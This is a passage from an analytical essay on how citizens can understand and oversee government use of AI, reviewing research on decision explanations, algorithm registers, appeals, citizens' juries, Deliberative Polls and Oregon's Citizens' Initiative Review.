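Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) was mainly about trust. He gave people descriptions of a refused visa and a suspected case of welfare fraud, and varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the person affected received an explanation. Explanations increased trust more than access to the algorithm did, though the effects differed between the two cases. This is encouraging for an agency that wants people to accept its decisions, but neither trust nor support for a technology amounts to oversight.

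More recent work on chatbots has found similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people AI answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the system also gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

These experiments may understate how much an explanation can help a claimant. Someone guessing the price of a stranger's flat has no private knowledge to check the model against. The woman who moved knows where she was living in March, so she can see that the reason is wrong when she reads it. The victims of Robodebt and Horizon also had first-hand knowledge of their own cases. This argument is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment in which people receive decisions about their own lives,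 some based on false records.

Plain writing helps people understand general information. In November 2017 the Bank of England began adding a short illustrated summary to its quarterly inflation report. David Bholat and colleagues tested this approach on a representative sample of the British public for *Enhancing central bank communications using simple and relatable information* (2019). People understood the main messages better from the illustrated summary than from the traditional text one. Another version, which related the news to people's daily lives, improved understanding further and raised trust. The experiment did not test whether people remembered the short text months later or would have looked for it themselves.

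Britain's algorithm register is layered too, with a short first tier for the public and a detailed second tier, according to the Open Government Partnership. But the short description of the benefit advances model uses the term "supervised machine learning classifier", which few claimants will understand. Using facts from further down the same entry, the department could have written: "A computer scores your request for an advance. If the score is high, a member of staff checks your request before we pay. If we approve it, the check usually adds about a day."

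### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

Requiring explanations may mean using less accurate systems if the most accurate ones are the hardest to explain. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, that considered how much accuracy they would give up for explainability. Each jury's 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, spent five days hearing from experts and discussing the question.

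The jurors considered using AI to diagnose strokes, match donated kidneys to patients, choose job applicants, and predict who would reoffend. For each use, they voted for one of three systems. The first gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. The second gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as an expert. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation.

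| Use | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Kidney transplant | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| Recruitment | 19% | 56% | 25% |
| Criminal justice | 42% | 36% | 22% |

In the health cases, most jurors thought that the right answer could save a life and an explanation could not. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you don't need to know the order in which the balls came up. In the other two cases, jurors valued explanations because they could help people learn and do better next time, and could help expose bias. The recruitment result is the least certain, because the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one.

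A flagged benefit claim seems more like the job and court cases than the stroke case, because the claimant may be in dispute with the agency and often has evidence that it lacks. A stroke patient wants the same thing as her doctor and rarely has evidence that would change the diagnosis.

The organisers set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear and consistent choice, so the votes show what people would prefer if they had to choose between accuracy and explanations, but not that they have to choose. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, which can use up to 137 facts about a person. It was right about 65% of the time, compared with about 67% for a simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions. Anyone could understand that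 formula, so a court could explain its predictions without losing accuracy. Before an agency asks the public to give up explanations for accuracy, it should show that it has tried a simple model and found it less accurate.

### What each tool is good for

Registers and explanations improve different kinds of understanding, but neither helps people learn much about outcomes unless someone has already measured them.

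| Tool | Awareness | Responsibility | Outcomes | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm register | That the agency uses a system, but not whether it flagged you | Good: usually names the office | Weak: mostly the agency's own claims | A general description |
| List of factors | Good | Only if the letter names the office | None | Good for one case |
| Smallest change | Good | Only if the letter names the office | None | One way the result could have differed |
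| Plain statement of reasons | Only if the letter mentions the system | Good for the caseworker's office, weak for whoever chose the system | None | Little, but often enough to dispute the decision |
| Plain-language summary | Good for people who see it | Good if it names the office | Good if it includes audited figures | Little |

The cheapest improvement would be to connect explanations to registers. A decision letter could give a plain reason, mention the system and link to its register entry, so that people could find the entry when they need it. The entry would also need error rates and a way to appeal, which most registers have no fields for.

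### What does a right to an explanation add without an appeal?

Some people already have a legal right to an explanation. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. Under European data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court clarified this right in February 2025, in a case where a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the check had used the personal data, and that a complex formula would not meet that standard. It suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

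A right that covers only "fully automated" decisions leaves out many public systems. Britain's welfare department states that its model for benefit advances makes no decisions, so such a right would not help someone whose request the model had flagged. That person can appeal against a refusal in the usual way, but there is no separate process for challenging the model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a broader right. When someone makes a serious decision based on a high-risk system's output, the person affected is entitled to an explanation of the system's role.

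Suppose the invented agency had to explain its decisions but allowed no appeals. The woman who moved would get her letter, see the mistake and still go six weeks without housing support. She could ask the database's owner to correct her moving date, or give the letter to a welfare adviser or reporter collecting such cases, but the explanation would mostly help other people later on.

If she could appeal but got no explanation, she would have to guess what to prove, like Canada's visa applicants, and might send bank statements when the agency wanted a lease. With both an explanation and an appeal, she could send the right document and have her payments back within days.

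People seem to distinguish between getting an explanation and being able to contest a decision. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about automated loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, while the chance to contest a decision made the process seem fairer. Telling people that a human oversaw the system had no detectable effect.

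Even a successful appeal may fix only one case. De Troya and colleagues found that the Dutch city did not track Avola's error rates, and they warn that officials may therefore handle complaints one by one without seeing a pattern. Abiri argues that a remedy should correct the rule as well as the result. Suppose that mismatched moving dates caused 400 of the invented agency's 4,000 wrongful checks, and that 40 of those households appealed and won. If the agency only restored their payments, the other 360 households would still be without theirs, and the same fault would trigger more wrongful checks next year. If it had to record and publish why each appeal succeeded, an engineer would see from 40 nearly identical entries that the fault lay in how the system reads addresses.

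## Can a randomly chosen group of citizens learn enough to judge AI policy?

An appeal can get a household its money back, but somebody still has to decide whether a benefits agency should use AI to pick which claims to investigate, and how many innocent households it may investigate for each bad claim it finds. Christiano would leave that trade-off to citizens, but Downs explained why few of them will ever study it. A mini-public asks a small group of them to study it. The citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry that weighed accuracy against explanations were one example. Universities, companies and an American county have since held others on AI, and some organisers measured what people learned.

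### How a Deliberative Poll works

Researchers have been most careful about measurement in the *Deliberative Poll*. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed it to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and help to consider it. Suppose a government uses one to decide whether the invented benefits agency should keep its AI system.

The organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey those who agree to take part, asking what they think of the system and what they know about it. Participants then receive a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal and that outside experts have checked for balance. They discuss the proposals in small groups, led by moderators who don't share their own opinions. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the panel answers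 in front of everyone. At the end, the participants take the survey again.

The participants do not have to agree on anything, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). The result is how much their individual answers changed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites earlier polls in which participants gained knowledge and average opinions changed substantially.

Some of that change might have happened anyway, so organisers usually survey a control group twice without giving it the briefing or the discussion. Suppose the share of participants who know that most flagged households did nothing wrong rises from 20% to 50%. In the same weeks a newspaper covers the story, and the share among the controls rises from 20% to 28%. The gain from the event is the participants' change minus the controls' change:

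(50 − 20) − (28 − 20) = 22 percentage points.

A citizens' assembly starts in a similar way. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes a version in which organizers invite a random sample of people, then choose members by lottery from those who accept. Members also hear from experts and talk in small groups, often over several weekends. Unlike participants in a Deliberative Poll, they then write recommendations for the government together and vote on them. Ireland held assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage, and France held one on climate change. It is usually harder to tell what members learned than in a Deliberative Poll, because few assemblies have a control group.

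### Norway's experiment

Staff at Norway's welfare agency choose which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. The agency was exploring whether AI could help them choose by predicting how long each person would be away. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (2024) describes a Deliberative Poll that Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues held on this idea and on using AI to help decide where refugees settle and which prisoners get parole.

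The researchers drew names from the national population registry, and 207 people took part in one of two online events in 2022. Arnesen's *Enhancing public sector AI* describes a five-hour day with an automated moderator. One group of 118 people discussed AI, and a control group of 89 discussed capturing and storing carbon dioxide. The control group also spent the day reading, talking and questioning experts, which makes it a better comparison than people who stayed at home. If only the AI group's views on AI changed, the pleasure of being consulted is unlikely to explain the change.

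The averages in the table come from the experiment's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024). Participants rated their own knowledge from "no knowledge at all" (scored here as 1) to "very good knowledge" (5). They rated their support for each use of AI from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The last column uses unrounded figures.

| | AI group, before | AI group, after | Controls, before | Controls, after | Gain |
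|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | 2.39 | 2.78 | 2.15 | 2.16 | 0.38 |
| Knowledge of how refugees are placed now | 2.07 | 2.56 | 1.91 | 1.89 | 0.52 |
| Knowledge of how sick-leave meetings are decided now | 2.11 | 2.48 | 2.03 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| Support for AI in placing refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | 0.88 |
| Support for AI in sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | 0.80 |
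| Support for AI in parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.97 |

A gain of 0.38 is equivalent to 38 in every 100 people moving up one step, for example from "little knowledge" to "somewhat good knowledge", while the rest stayed where they were. That is a decent gain for one day, although the average participant still ended below "somewhat good". But participants rated their own knowledge, and Rozenblit and Keil showed how unreliable such ratings can be. The true gain could be smaller than 0.38 if the day of discussion left people overconfident, or larger if explaining things aloud made them realize how little they knew.

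Support rose by almost a full point for every use, enough to move the average on parole from mild opposition to mild support. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that this adds experimental evidence to surveys in which people who know more about AI support it more. The experiment is good evidence that the event raised both knowledge and support, but weaker evidence that the knowledge caused the increase in support, because participants also heard arguments and met experts, and the researchers did not vary these separately.

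We also can't tell much from the even rise about whether participants became better judges of AI. They were warier of parole than of the other two uses at the start, and the gap was about the same at the end. Perhaps all three ideas were good and people were right to warm to them. A harder test would have included a system that doesn't work, to see whether support for it fell.

### Meta's forum in four countries

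In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people deliberated online over a weekend, in separate national events, and 1,108 controls only took the surveys. Participants considered 38 proposals on matters such as whether chatbots may offend people or have romantic relationships with them. Software ran the small groups, managing the speaking queue and prompting quiet participants.

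This forum tested knowledge with a quiz of five questions instead of self-ratings. The table shows the share of participants who answered correctly before and after. (A chatbot "hallucinates" when it makes up false information.)

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is a way of using chatbots? | 40% → 45% | 40% → 45% | 60% → 63% | 69% → 76% |
| What are some of the challenges of using them? | 23% → 26% | 31% → 43% | 33% → 47% | 51% → 63% |
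| How do they work? | 38% → 37% | 44% → 49% | 41% → 47% | 30% → 37% |
| What does it mean when they hallucinate? | 25% → 33% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 34% → 50% |
| What data do language models train on? | 23% → 27% | 28% → 41% | 13% → 21% | 20% → 24% |
| Average | 30% → 34% | 36% → 48% | 35% → 45% | 41% → 50% |

German participants improved the most, from 1.8 correct answers out of five to 2.4. Brazilian participants improved by about 0.2. People did best on hallucinations, a new term with a simple meaning, and improved less on how chatbots work. After a weekend on the subject, the average participant in every country still answered no more than about half the questions correctly.

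On questions with only one right answer, the share of "don't know" answers tended to fall where the share of correct answers rose. Chang and colleagues infer that people were mostly filling gaps in their knowledge instead of correcting false beliefs. But the chapter on knowledge reports only the participants' scores, so readers can't subtract any change in the control group. If the controls had also improved by 5 points, perhaps because chatbots were in the news that autumn, subtracting their improvement would reduce the average German gain from 11 points to about 6.

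Participants became more positive about AI and also more aware of its biases, which is a better sign for oversight than a rise in approval alone. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in each country, and agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

### Colorado's law and AI agents

In October 2025, a Deliberative Poll considered a Colorado law on predictive systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. This subject is much closer than chatbots to the decisions that make people lose housing support. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The participants discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties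 of the companies that develop such systems and the organisations that use them.

The agenda therefore covered responsibility, which neither the Norwegian survey nor the Meta quiz tested. Participants could not have learned how well the law worked because it was not yet in force. The state had passed it in 2024 and, GovTech reports, later postponed enforcement from February to June 2026. The Colorado group was also small. If 60% of 52 people support a proposal, the true share among people like them could plausibly be from 47% to 73%. With 202 people, the range is about 53% to 67%.

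A month later the same lab and its partners, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, held a forum on AI agents with 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the latter if the agent had to protect privacy or get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

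These are sensible preferences, and like the votes on data centers, they don't require much technical knowledge. The announced findings describe what participants wanted, so they are not evidence of how much anyone learned.

### Assemblies that write proposals

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. On the first day they heard a lecture on how AI works and questioned two members of the national parliament. On the second day they heard more from experts and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. They reduced these to five on the third day and wrote 20 proposals on the last, editing the wording together on a large screen.

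The citizens asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit whether AI is used ethically, and a label for work made by humans. They also proposed a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Several of these proposals would help other citizens oversee AI. An audit body, for example, can produce the figures on outcomes that the public lacks. But the proposals are broad, and a government could accept one like "adopt a national AI strategy" without changing anything it does.

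Snohomish County, north of Seattle, gave its assembly a narrower question about how the county's own government should use AI. It did so after a radio station reported that some local governments in the state were using AI without clear policies. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends in 2026 and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* both say that 29 residents met. The columnists Barrett and Greene write that the organisers chose 40 people and a majority of them took part, which probably explains the difference.

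Neither assembly could make anyone carry out its proposals. The Swiss organisers promised to publicise theirs and explore how they might feed into later debates, but a university can do little more than that. Snohomish County's assembly had a more direct way to influence policy. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* reported beforehand that the council was expected to announce which recommendations it would carry out, and why. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, reports that the council recognised the assembly's work in July, and Sanford wrote that council members would consider making the recommendations law. Recognition doesn't commit the council to act, whereas a reply to each of the 35 recommendations, with reasons, would let residents see which ones it had turned down.

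### Learning enough for what?

The best evidence from these events shows that people learned a little about how AI works in general. Three of the five questions in Meta's quiz were about that, and two were about uses and challenges. None covered who is responsible for a system or how often it makes mistakes, the main things citizens would need to know to judge the benefits agency.

The Norwegian survey came closest to testing what people need to know to compare AI with the current system, because two of its three knowledge questions were about how officials make decisions now. But Norway was not yet using AI for these decisions, so participants were judging a plan, and the briefing could not include Norwegian error rates for it.

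An agency that already uses an AI system should be able to provide the system's error rates, which the organisers could put in the briefing next to those of random checks. A randomly chosen group is well suited to this sort of question because participants can also question the people responsible.

Quizzes may also make learning look deeper than it is. Everything people needed for Meta's quiz was in the briefing, so a participant could have raised her score by remembering a definition. The quiz does show whether people took in the material, but an overseer has to apply what she has learned to a case she hasn't seen. Organisers could test this by showing participants a new statement at the end, such as a minister saying that a system "found 1,000 bad claims", and asking what else they would want to know. Someone who asked for the figures the minister had left out would have learned something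 useful.

Some of the gains will probably fade. The Norwegians took their final survey on the day of the event, when the experts' answers were still fresh, and the Ugandan parents who listened to a podcast about medical claims lost most of their gain within a year. Forgetting matters less for a mini-public than for a school, because jurors no longer need the evidence once they have delivered a verdict, and participants in a Deliberative Poll give their final opinions before they go home. The members of an assembly have more reason to remember, because the government may take months to reply, and they are among the few people who could tell whether the reply makes sense.

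### Who chooses the question, and who pays?

Meta's forum covered a dozen topics, all about how chatbots should behave and none about who outside the company should check whether they behave that way. Participants can learn a great deal about the options they are given and still have no say over those the organisers left out.

Organisers can limit their own influence in several ways. At Meta's forum, an advisory committee vetted the briefing, each proposal came with arguments on both sides, and the groups wrote their own questions for the experts. For the forum on AI agents, the reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and academics from two Indian universities. These checks should catch a slanted briefing, but they are less likely to widen the agenda because reviewers mostly comment on the proposals they receive.

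Assemblies give members more freedom, as in Switzerland, where members chose the five issues themselves. The Norwegian Board of Technology took a middle course, fixing the cases but leaving the advice open. It gave 26 randomly selected citizens three stories about imagined public services, including an AI psychologist and a system that predicts which young people will need help. The participants were positive about AI overall, but they advised the authorities to be cautious with predictions and to start where the consequences are small.

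*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites experiments that separate the parts of a Deliberative Poll, which give limited evidence on whether the discussion matters or only the reading. In one, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Cynthia Farrar and colleagues had people around New Haven, Connecticut, discuss two local issues in different orders and surveyed them in between. Discussion changed opinions considerably on sharing tax revenue between towns, which few people had thought about, but only slightly on an airport expansion that was already widely debated. Many uses of AI in government are more like the tax question because people have few settled views on them, so a good event can help participants a lot, but a slanted one could mislead them just as easily.

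Company sponsorship is an obvious worry, but it isn't needed to explain why participants came to view AI more favourably. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum and helped to run it, and participants left with a better opinion of AI. Support for AI also rose in the Norwegian project, which the Research Council of Norway funded, and the Swiss participants reported a more favourable view by the end. Company money could still affect which questions people get to discuss.

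Public institutions have interests as well. EPFL's AI centre hosted the Swiss assembly, funded it jointly with a foundation, and supplied the main lecturer. In one of their 20 proposals, the assembly members asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of who should get it. They may well have thought of this themselves, since people in the region already trusted universities far more than technology companies. A separate association, Demoscan, designed and ran the discussions to keep them neutral, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. That rating is reassuring about how the staff behaved, but it can't show whether a different lecturer would have led to different proposals.

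Five foundations paid for the Snohomish County assembly. FIDE North America, which specialises in such assemblies, advised on its design and agreed to evaluate it, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*. An evaluator who had no part in the design would be better placed to criticise it.

### Who says yes?

Random selection gives everyone a similar chance of an invitation, but most people turn it down.

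| Event | People approached | People who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | 24,001 drawn from the registry | 207 |
| Meta forum, 2023 | 16,344 interviewed | 1,545 |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 7,000 invited, of whom 177 were willing and available | 40 |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 15,000 letters | 40 chosen, 29 reported as taking part |

The Swiss and American organisers wanted only 40 people, so their figures exaggerate how many refused. In Norway, fewer than one person in 100 took part. For *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, Jacquet (2017) interviewed people in Belgium who had declined invitations. Some had no time, disliked public meetings or doubted their own competence, and others expected the event to change nothing.

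People who accept the invitation are probably keener to learn than those who decline. In Norway, 61% of participants had higher education, compared with 36% of those who declined, and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 69%. The researchers' results barely changed when they adjusted them to match the population by age, sex and county, but they did not adjust for education, where the gap was largest. A sample with fewer graduates might have learned less, or it might have learned more because it had more to learn.

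Organisers can correct part of the imbalance. In Switzerland, people with a university education made up 44% of those who answered the first questionnaire and 49% of those willing to attend. A weighted lottery reduced their share to 37.5% of the final group. Meta's researchers weighted their results by age, sex and education. Neither method can adjust for differences in curiosity unless someone also measures curiosity among people who did not take part.

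The fairest comparison may be with the other ways governments hear from citizens. *Who Deliberate?* (2025), a study of the Norwegian registry data by Arnesen and Jon Kåre Skiple that is summarised in fAIrgov's *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, found that young people and immigrants, who often don't vote, were well represented at the Norwegian events without any special effort. People were more willing to come if they were paid more or didn't have to reveal their opinions in public. Both measures cost little compared with redesigning a benefits system.

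Even a representative group would usually leave out the people who know most about a system's failures, because there are so few of them. If one household in 400 loses a payment each year, a random group of 40 has only about a 10% chance of including anyone who lost one. Without such a member, the group might judge the system without hearing from anyone it had harmed. In Snohomish County, organisers hand-delivered about 250 invitations to social service organisations and care providers to reach people a mailing list would miss. For a decision about benefits, organisers could also call claimants and welfare advisers as witnesses.

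## Can what a small group learns inform everyone else?

Forty residents who spend three weekends studying a benefits agency's AI system may come to understand it well, but the other voters will know no more than before. In Oregon, a small group of citizens studies a question and writes a one-page statement of what they learned, which the state mails to every registered voter. Researchers have tested such statements on more than 10,000 people, so we know quite a lot about what readers can learn from them.

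### A page for every voter

Oregonians vote directly on proposed laws, called ballot measures. In 2009 the state set up the Citizens' Initiative Review to help them. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A commission picks a measure, and an outside organisation assembles a panel of 20 to 24 voters, chosen at random to resemble the electorate. For four or five days the panel questions campaigners from both sides and independent experts, and discusses the measure in small groups. It then writes a page with the key facts and the strongest accurate arguments for and against, and the state prints this page in its official voters' pamphlet.

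Suppose a state voted on whether the invented benefits agency may keep its AI system. The page might show how often the system and random checks each stop payments to innocent households, and for how long. Voters would then have the main facts about outcomes without having to find an audit report.

### What readers learned

Gastil and colleagues combined experiments on 13 reviews, held from 2010 to 2018 in Oregon and four other states. In the month before each election, they surveyed registered voters, 10,872 in all, leaving out anyone who had already seen the panel's statement or the official guide. They randomly chose who would read the statement, then asked everyone whether certain claims about the measure were true, with 82 claims across the 13 reviews. They scored each answer from −2 (confident and wrong) to 2 (confident and right), with 0 for "don't know".

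Reading the statement raised scores by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. The clear gains ranged from 0.10 to 0.40. Only the first review, on mandatory prison sentences, produced no improvement.

The size of the gain in correct answers is less clear, because Gastil and colleagues give two figures. In one, 44% of answers were correct among people who had not seen the statement and about 60% among those who had, a gap of 16 points. In the other, the statement raised correct answers by about 10 points. The larger figure seems to come from pooling all the answers, which can mislead if readers were asked about easier ballot measures more often than non-readers were. Suppose a statement teaches nobody anything, and 60% of people are right about an easy measure and 30% about a hard one. If 80% of readers but only 20% of non-readers were asked about the easy measure, 54% of readers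 and 36% of non-readers would be right.

Something like this probably happened. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) reanalysed the same data. Its supplement gives raw average scores of 0.21 without the statement and 0.55 with it, a gap of about 0.28 standard deviations. That is about one and a half times the 0.18 that Gastil and colleagues found by averaging the effects for each measure. The paper's main estimate is that the statement multiplied the odds of a better answer by 1.45, which raises a 44% chance (odds of 0.79) to 53% (odds of 1.14).

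Wrong answers fell by about 8 points, so the share of "don't know" answers hardly changed. Participants in Meta's forum on chatbots, by contrast, seemed mostly to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Oregon voters get the official guide anyway, so it matters whether they learn anything from the statement that they don't learn from the guide. The last two rows of the table cover only some of the measures.

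| Comparison | Correct without the statement | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 reviews | 44% | About 54% |
| Official guide alone, or the statement alone | 44% | 50% |
| Official guide alone, or the guide and the statement | 49% | 60% |

The statements did not help with every claim. For 69 of the 82 claims, the researchers had enough answers to detect a moderate effect. Accuracy clearly rose on 33 of them, showed no clear change on another 33, and fell on three. The three falls may be due to chance, because the usual test wrongly finds a fall 2.5% of the time, or on about two claims in 69, when the statements have no effect. After the researchers corrected for testing so many claims, 21 of the gains remained and none of the falls did.

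Democrats and Republicans gained about equally. This is encouraging because Kahan and colleagues found that people who knew more science were further apart on climate change. But the panels mostly studied technical questions, such as a tax on companies' receipts, rather than moral ones, and none of the 13 reviews was about AI.

Ársælsson and Gastil found that age, sex, education and interest in politics made no clear difference to how much readers gained. Asian, Black and Hispanic readers gained slightly less than white readers. For example, the share of answers that were both right and confident rose by about 10 points among white readers and 7 among Hispanic readers. Neither prior knowledge nor faith in discussion explained the gap. One possible reason is that a panel of two dozen people in a mostly white state may include only one or two members of any given minority, so readers from that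 minority may doubt that the panel considered their concerns.

The surveys tested people soon after they read the statement, so they do not show how long the knowledge lasts, but the election was at most a month away.

### From readers to an electorate

According to Gastil and colleagues, more than 40% of Oregon voters seek out the statement when it appears in the pamphlet. If 40% read it and readers gain 10 points, the average gain across the electorate is

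0.40 × 10 = 4 percentage points.

In a state with a million voters, 40,000 more people would get a typical question right. The table shows the average gain for other combinations.

| Share of voters who read the statement | Readers gain 5 points | Readers gain 10 points | Readers gain 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Doubling the number of readers helps as much as doubling what each reader learns, and it is probably easier. There is a limit to how much the panel can improve one page, but the state can deliver that page to every household.

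The 4-point estimate could be too high, because people may read less carefully at home than in a survey. It could also be too low, because it assumes that readers tell nobody else what they learned. All the readers also rely on the same panel, so if it gets a fact wrong, their mistakes will not cancel out as independent mistakes do in Condorcet's theorem.

The November 2026 votes on data centers would have suited a review of this kind. A panel in Grove City, Ohio, could have asked an energy economist whether keeping data centers out of the town would lower its electricity bills, and then sent the answer to every voter.

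### Hearing about it on the news

Most mini-publics have no mailing list, so their members give a report to officials, and everyone else learns about it from the news, if at all. Reporters covering the G1000, a large Belgian citizens' summit, wrote about its fundraising and the quality of the sandwiches, but had mostly lost interest by the end. Leino, Jäske and Setälä (2025) recount this episode in *Mini-Public's Statements and Media as Transmitters of Deliberative Judgments* and describe their own experiment on what people can learn from news coverage.

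In November 2022, 33 randomly selected residents of Lapland, in northern Finland, spent two weekends discussing how to manage the region's forests as the climate changes. Their statement described the state of the forests and the main problems, then made ten recommendations. The public broadcaster ran a story headlined "The Citizens' Jury wants to limit the felling of young forests in Lapland". It covered three of the recommendations and left out the sections on the facts and the problems.

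Leino and colleagues randomly assigned other residents to read the statement, the news story or neither, then surveyed them all. The statement increased factual knowledge, while the news story had mixed effects. The story also seems to have made people see the region's forest management as less legitimate, but the statement had no effect on this. Readers of the story learned that the jury wanted to restrict logging and was worried that Lapland's forests were absorbing less carbon, but they did not get the background the jury gave before its recommendations. This is one story about one jury, but the problem is probably common, because a controversial proposal makes a better headline than a balanced summary.

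Research on other mini-publics offers more evidence about attitudes than about knowledge. In a systematic review cited by Leino and colleagues, Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet (2021) concluded that mini-publics can change what non-participants think about a policy and make them more willing to join future discussions. Knobloch (2019), in *Improving access to information and restoring the public’s faith in democracy*, reports that knowing about such panels, or using their information, can strengthen people's faith in self-government. That faith may suffer if nothing happens afterwards, because some experiments suggest that governments lose legitimacy when they dismiss a mini-public's recommendations.

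France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, in which 150 randomly chosen people proposed ways to cut emissions, was much better known than most such conventions. Even so, *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* reports that only 22% of the public had heard of it in a first survey and 42% in a second. Among those who had heard of it by the second survey, 74% doubted that its members were representative. More than 65% of the public supported each measure the convention wanted to put to a referendum. People may have just liked the measures, so their support is not evidence that they learned anything from the convention.

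### Should people who weren't there defer?

Mark Warren and John Gastil (2015), in *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?*, argue that mini-publics can serve as trusted proxies for busy voters. No voter can study every question, so everyone relies on cues from others. Parties and campaigners want to win, and experts may not share the voter's values. The members of a mini-public are randomly chosen citizens who are not competing in an election and have had time to learn what the voter would have learned in their place.

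Cristina Lafont objects to this in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Members of a mini-public resemble the public when they arrive, but they may not when they leave, because learning changes their opinions. In the Norwegian experiment, participants went from mildly opposing AI in parole decisions to mildly supporting it. Suppose a Norwegian who wasn't there still opposes it, and the government tells her to accept the result because people like her reached it. She can reply that people like her disagreed with it until the event. She hasn't heard the arguments that changed their minds, and she can't vote the participants out. Lafont thinks deferring to such a group bypasses the public, which still has to live under the policy. She would rather have mini-publics give citizens reasons and alert them to problems, so that the wider public can make up its own mind.

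The two sides disagree less about Oregon's review than they appear to. Ársælsson and Gastil reply to Lafont that the review informs voters without taking away any of their authority. A voter can read the panel's page and use its facts to vote against what most of the panel would have chosen.

Voters might still copy the panel without weighing the facts. If they did, people who trusted it should learn and change their votes much more than people who didn't. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) tested this with survey experiments in three states. The panel's statements improved knowledge and swayed votes, but these effects were largely independent of trust. Explaining how the panel worked did not make people trust it more, and one result suggests that telling them it had heard balanced testimony made them trust it less. In the larger set of surveys, people with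 more faith in discussion gained somewhat more knowledge, so trust probably helps a little. A separate analysis cited by Leino and colleagues found that voters changed their intentions because of the facts they had learned. These results suggest that readers mostly used the page as information, as Lafont wants.

Her objection is much stronger when a government adopts a mini-public's recommendations without a public vote. The survey experiment *Deliberative Mini-Publics as Political Decision Mechanism* found that respondents tended to give such groups moderate influence and were much more willing to let a referendum decide. French respondents were less consistent. Only 28% said in the second survey that they were confident randomly chosen people could deliberate productively on complex issues, yet 63% wanted a permanent assembly of 150 such people with a veto over laws.

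### Should everyone deliberate?

James Fishkin, who developed the Deliberative Poll, wants many more people to take part in the discussion itself. In *Deliberation Day* (2004), he and Bruce Ackerman proposed a public holiday shortly before each national election, on which citizens would meet in small groups and receive $150 for attending. Software now makes such discussions cheaper. In 2021 his team had 962 Americans discuss climate and energy online in 104 groups, with an automated moderator that limited each turn to 45 seconds. By the end, their average opinion had shifted on 66 of 72 questions.

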